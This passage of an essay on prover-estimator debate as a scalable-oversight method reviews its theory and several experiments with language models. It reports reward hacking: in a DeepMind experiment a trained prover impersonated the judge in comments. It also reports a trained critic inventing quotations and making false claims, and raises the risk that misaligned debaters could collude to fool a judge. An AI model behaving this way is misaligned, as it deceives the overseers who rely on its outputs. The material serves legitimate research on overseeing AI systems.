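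The true answers are needed to find each test that Alice could exploit, so that Bob's credences can be corrected. If the tolerance is δ and Alice splits each claim into *q* subclaims, one round of the debate needs at most

9 · 2<sup>*q*</sup> / δ<sup>2</sup>

corrections. With four subclaims and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 14,400.

A list of that many tests would be easy to store, but someone still has to find the right ones. The two prime factors of RSA-2048 would fit in a few lines of text, but knowing this does not help anyone find them. Similarly, the theorem shows that a calculation of limited size could implement a good Bob, but it does not show whether training would find him.

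Training can use much less information than the proof can. The judge decides only one leaf in each debate, and all the earlier bets compare Bob's credences only with each other. A weather forecaster could learn similarly by comparing Monday's forecast for Sunday with Tuesday's, provided that Sunday's weather corrects Saturday's forecast, which then corrects Friday's, and so on back to Monday. Bob likewise has to learn to predict leaves before his credences in them can correct his credences in the claims above. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, often succeeds with this kind of feedback, but the theorem does not cover it.

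Small errors also take many debates to detect. Suppose Bob gives 75% to a group of claims of which 76% are true. The judge would have to decide about 1,800 of them before the standard error in the observed frequency fell to one percentage point. Alice also chooses which leaf the judge sees, which concentrates the feedback on the credences she is trying to exploit. Bob learns little about the subclaims she avoids, and he may be badly wrong about them if she starts choosing them.

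### Letting the estimator catch up

The proof avoids the problem of changing habits by fixing Alice's strategy before it constructs Bob's. The corresponding outcome in game theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best given that the other, the follower, will respond as well as possible. Alice can lead because honest play with a stable argument earns her a positive reward against any Bob. The proof builds Bob's strategy from hers, so he has to follow.

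The order matters in training too. Suppose each of Alice's false arguments has two subclaims, and she always puts the false one first. Bob learns to give the first subclaim credence 0 and the second credence 1, so she cannot profit by betting on either. If she starts putting the false one second, she can bet that Bob's credence in it is too high, and she wins 1 at the leaf in every debate until he learns the new habit, when she can switch back. If both debaters learn at the same speed, Alice may learn from the rewards to keep moving the flaw instead of answering correctly.

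"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" therefore recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Alice then always trains against a Bob who has nearly caught up with her current strategy. In the example, he would learn the new habit before she gained much from it.

The paper's equilibrium theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if each debater's average payoff falls short of the best available by less than 0.01/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With ρ = 2 and two splits, this limit is 0.00125. Bob has to stay within the limit against every strategy Alice might switch to, as well as the one she is using. Even measuring such small shortfalls takes many debates, because a single leaf can change the payoff by 1. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 from one debate to the next, it takes 160,000 debates to bring the standard error of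 the average down to 0.00125. Training might still succeed with much larger shortfalls.

A high average payoff for Alice is good evidence that training has succeeded only if Bob is playing close to his best. In the earlier example with one split and ρ = 2, Alice received 0.75 if she could spot a false subclaim that Bob couldn't, while an honest Alice received 0.25. If she received 0.75 this way in a third of debates and nothing in the rest, her average would also be 0.25.

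Developers could check whether any of Alice's winnings come from Bob's mistakes by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her winnings fell, some of them must have come from his mistakes. If they stayed the same, Bob might already be playing as well as possible, or training might have stopped improving him for some other reason.

### A prover and an estimator built from small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, implemented the protocol with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. Alice and Bob started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Two more capable models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each leaf several times, and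 the majority verdict counted.

Guan and Hou trained Alice and Bob for up to 100 iterations, with three debates about each claim in a batch. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, at most 20 times in total, so that Bob could respond to her current strategy. The rewards differed from those in the protocol.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Guan and Hou's experiment |
|---|---|---|
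| How Bob learns | He loses whatever Alice wins from her bets | He matches his credences to labels based on the judge models' verdicts |
| How Alice learns | She bets on errors in Bob's credences and earns a small opening reward | She earns rewards, based on the judge models' verdicts, for exposing poor credences and for reaching correct answers |
| Form of Bob's credences | A probability for every combination of subclaims | Either one distribution or a separate probability for each subclaim |

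Guan and Hou scored Bob with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every claim. If 60% of the claims are true, someone who always says 60% averages 0.24.

Before training, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 held-out questions to see how much the scores varied by chance. They averaged Bob's Brier score over groups of three debates, and the averages varied widely. A few groups had a perfect score of zero, but only because Bob gave no valid probability. Averages over so few debates could not reveal an improvement as small as the one from 0.25 to 0.24.

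Training made little difference. Bob's score avoided some of the worst peaks early on, but did not improve steadily. His accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her outputs stayed close to the original model's, and Guan and Hou conclude that a prover with frozen weights would probably have behaved much the same.

Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with larger Llama models, of three billion and eight billion parameters, which did no better. Bob's scores still fluctuated heavily and Alice's average reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for only 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob's credences were close to 50% at every level, although he had access to the passage.

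Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their abstract describes agents that exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settle into uninformative play. The training results fit the second description better, because Alice hardly changed and so cannot have learned much about exploiting Bob. But the results don't show that training led to a bad equilibrium either, because it did not clearly move play toward any equilibrium. A model that cannot write a relevant subclaim, or judge whether one is true, will play badly under almost any rewards.

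The experiment also gave Bob a different task from the one in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained him for calibration because they understood the theory to require a truthful estimator, but the theorem requires only that Alice should not profit. In the earlier example, Bob has a secret method for factoring. If he hides it and assigns each of four subclaims a probability of 3/4, his average Brier score is 0.1875, and if he reveals the correct answers it is 0. A Brier score therefore rewards him for revealing what he knows, which is the aim of ELK, whereas Alice's bets do not.

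Bob also had labels that he would not get in practice, since developers cannot label subclaims they are unable to check. He failed to learn even with these labels, which suggests that the models were too weak for the task. His failure is therefore little evidence about whether the protocol's own rewards would work on better models. Guan and Hou accept that their results do not refute the protocol. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations, and note that they did not build any arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

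### Debate training without credences

Much more capable models have learned from a simpler form of debate. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using problems like those in a difficult American mathematics competition. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. A single model plays both Alice and Bob, and the judge stays fixed throughout training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

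They compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the same judge rewarded her without hearing from Bob. In the other, she earned rewards for matching the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

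Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The researchers consider debate's effect later in training more important. When the judge worked alone, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. With Bob present, she did not develop these tricks and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

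The experiment also gives some evidence on whether debaters will keep adapting to each other's habits in cycles. The researchers paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice improved until training was about 40% complete and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycles afterwards. The comparison covered only neighbouring versions, so it could have missed slower cycles. Each role supplied roughly half of the training data, so Bob did not get the extra updates that "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" recommends. However, the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable.

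Bob did not stay honest during training. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. By the end, he rarely conceded anything, whether he had those instructions or ones telling him to argue against Alice as strongly as possible. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

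The researchers accept this. Their post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues for a client, guilty or not. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as the game improves her answers. Alice's accuracy improved although Bob did not report his beliefs truthfully, which supports one part of the case against the reduction to ELK.

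Rewards also overrode dishonest instructions. The researchers told Alice to give wrong final answers, and she did so at first, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution. As training continued, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They describe this as a fairly mild test, because a model that learned dishonesty in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt. They add in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

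The success also depended on limiting Bob's criticism to 150 words. In early runs without this limit, he wrote at length, won almost every debate and caused Alice's accuracy to collapse. The researchers think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. But a word limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

The critic that Wells and colleagues trained also learned to exploit its judge, in that case by making baseless criticisms. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that their model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, could already solve most of the problems. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

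An estimator would have fewer opportunities to mislead the judge in this way. In prover-estimator debate, Bob contributes only numbers, so he can't invent quotations or write in capital letters, and in the last round the judge evaluates the leaf rather than his criticism. Alice still writes the text that the judge reads, so she could learn the same tricks she learned when the DeepMind judge worked alone.

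Neither experiment tests whether training can deal with obfuscation. Alice writes out her whole solution for Bob and the judge to read. She does not split it into subclaims that get harder to evaluate, and Bob does not estimate the probability of each step. The DeepMind team measured how often Alice's answers were correct and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Those results are encouraging for short arguments, which debate could in principle already handle under the 2020 rules.

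### Whether the opponent has to learn

In the proof, Bob adapts to Alice. A fixed opponent would take much less compute, and in one experiment the research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear advantage in using one that adapts. The group imitated training by generating many answers to a question and choosing those that did best in debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged every resulting debate. The group could then simulate an Alice who submits the best of ten solutions, and a Bob who either gives an unselected criticism or picks the most damaging of ten.

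The method was applied to 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and letting Alice reply increased her accuracy further. On the mathematical proofs, replies lowered her accuracy, and giving Alice extra reasoning worked better than debate. In all three subjects, selecting Bob's best criticisms made almost no difference.

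The DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion, that Bob has to train alongside Alice. It based this on early runs in which Bob was a separate model that did not learn. In those runs, Alice did no better than the judge did alone, and sometimes did worse.

Differences between the two methods could explain this disagreement. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that choosing the best of ten solutions to one question does not let Alice learn a trick and use it on the next question. In real training, she can discover something that a fixed Bob always overlooks and use it thousands of times. Arcadia Alignment also had too few questions to detect a small benefit from a better Bob, and the DeepMind runs with a fixed critic were preliminary. An adaptive Bob would probably matter more when the argument is obfuscated, because he has to match his doubts to the places where Alice hides flaws.

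### Knowing that an answer is wrong

The honest expert in the 2020 experiments sometimes suspected that an argument was wrong but couldn't explain why to the judge. The DeepMind team found a similar gap between recognising a wrong answer and persuading a judge. It trained Bob in two ways on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the correct answers as labels. In the first, Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong. In the second, he earned rewards for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. The team attributes this to a stubborn judge or noisy feedback.

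This result favours estimators over critics. If Bob can recognise a wrong solution but struggles to convince anyone, a protocol that asks him for a probability can use his knowledge without an explanation. But the experiment does not show that he would give useful credences in debate. The team trained him with correct answers, which prover-estimator debate provides only at the leaves, and he classified only complete solutions. A model can also classify well but be badly calibrated. For example, if Bob is right about 90% of solutions but says he is 99.9% sure every time, Alice can make money by betting against him.

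Judges also find it hard to tell when a critic is wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics to the earlier comparison of debate and consultancy on code and logic problems. Debate significantly improved the judge's accuracy in five of eight combinations of subject and models, by up to about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles. The models received no training in debate, and the critic could choose to agree with a proposed solution.

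Elasky and colleagues also measured recall, the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies correctly. With one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as judge, recall was 90% when the critic was right and 56% when it was wrong. This gap may be partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were often just approving what the critic said. Julian Michael, commenting on the post, objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than a debate opponent. The critics had also not been rewarded for winning, so the experiment does not show whether they would remain as helpful after training.

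Developers could try to train credences directly by asking a model questions with known answers and scoring its responses with a proper scoring rule. A model does best on those questions by using everything it knows, but the scores cannot distinguish a model that predicts the truth from one that predicts the labels, as with the two SmartVault reporters. Rewarding a model for honest reports about itself has the same problem, because developers can check the reports only when they already know what the model did or knew.

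Prover-estimator debate requires less of Bob than truthful reporting, because he only has to pass the tests that Alice can carry out. A direct experiment would therefore measure how much Alice wins with arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. Guan and Hou recommend running such an experiment only after several simpler steps have worked. They would first make sure that the verdicts are consistent, then collect sensible subclaims, train Bob on them until his calibration improves on new ones, and finally train both debaters together.

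One way to run the final step is to use factoring. The experimenters could multiply pairs of large secret primes and ask whether each product is prime. Alice could falsely answer yes, and support this with two claims, that there is no factor in the lower part of the range and that there is none in the upper part. Only the experimenters would know which claim was false, and they could act as judge. Alice could also truthfully answer no, and support this with 21 remainders from a primality test, any one of which would prove her right.

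Suppose ρ = 2 and there is one split. If Bob assigns a 50% chance to a factor being in each half of the range, and no chance to both halves being empty, Alice can average no more than zero by arguing for the false answer. She can guarantee an average of at least 0.25 by arguing for the true one. If training moved Alice from arguing for the false answer to arguing for the true one, Bob would have learned suitable credences from the game without locating any factor. The experimenters could then make his task harder by adding a clue about the factor to Alice's notes and letting Bob read them. He would have to learn to use the clue as well as she does, or she would gain an advantage from it.
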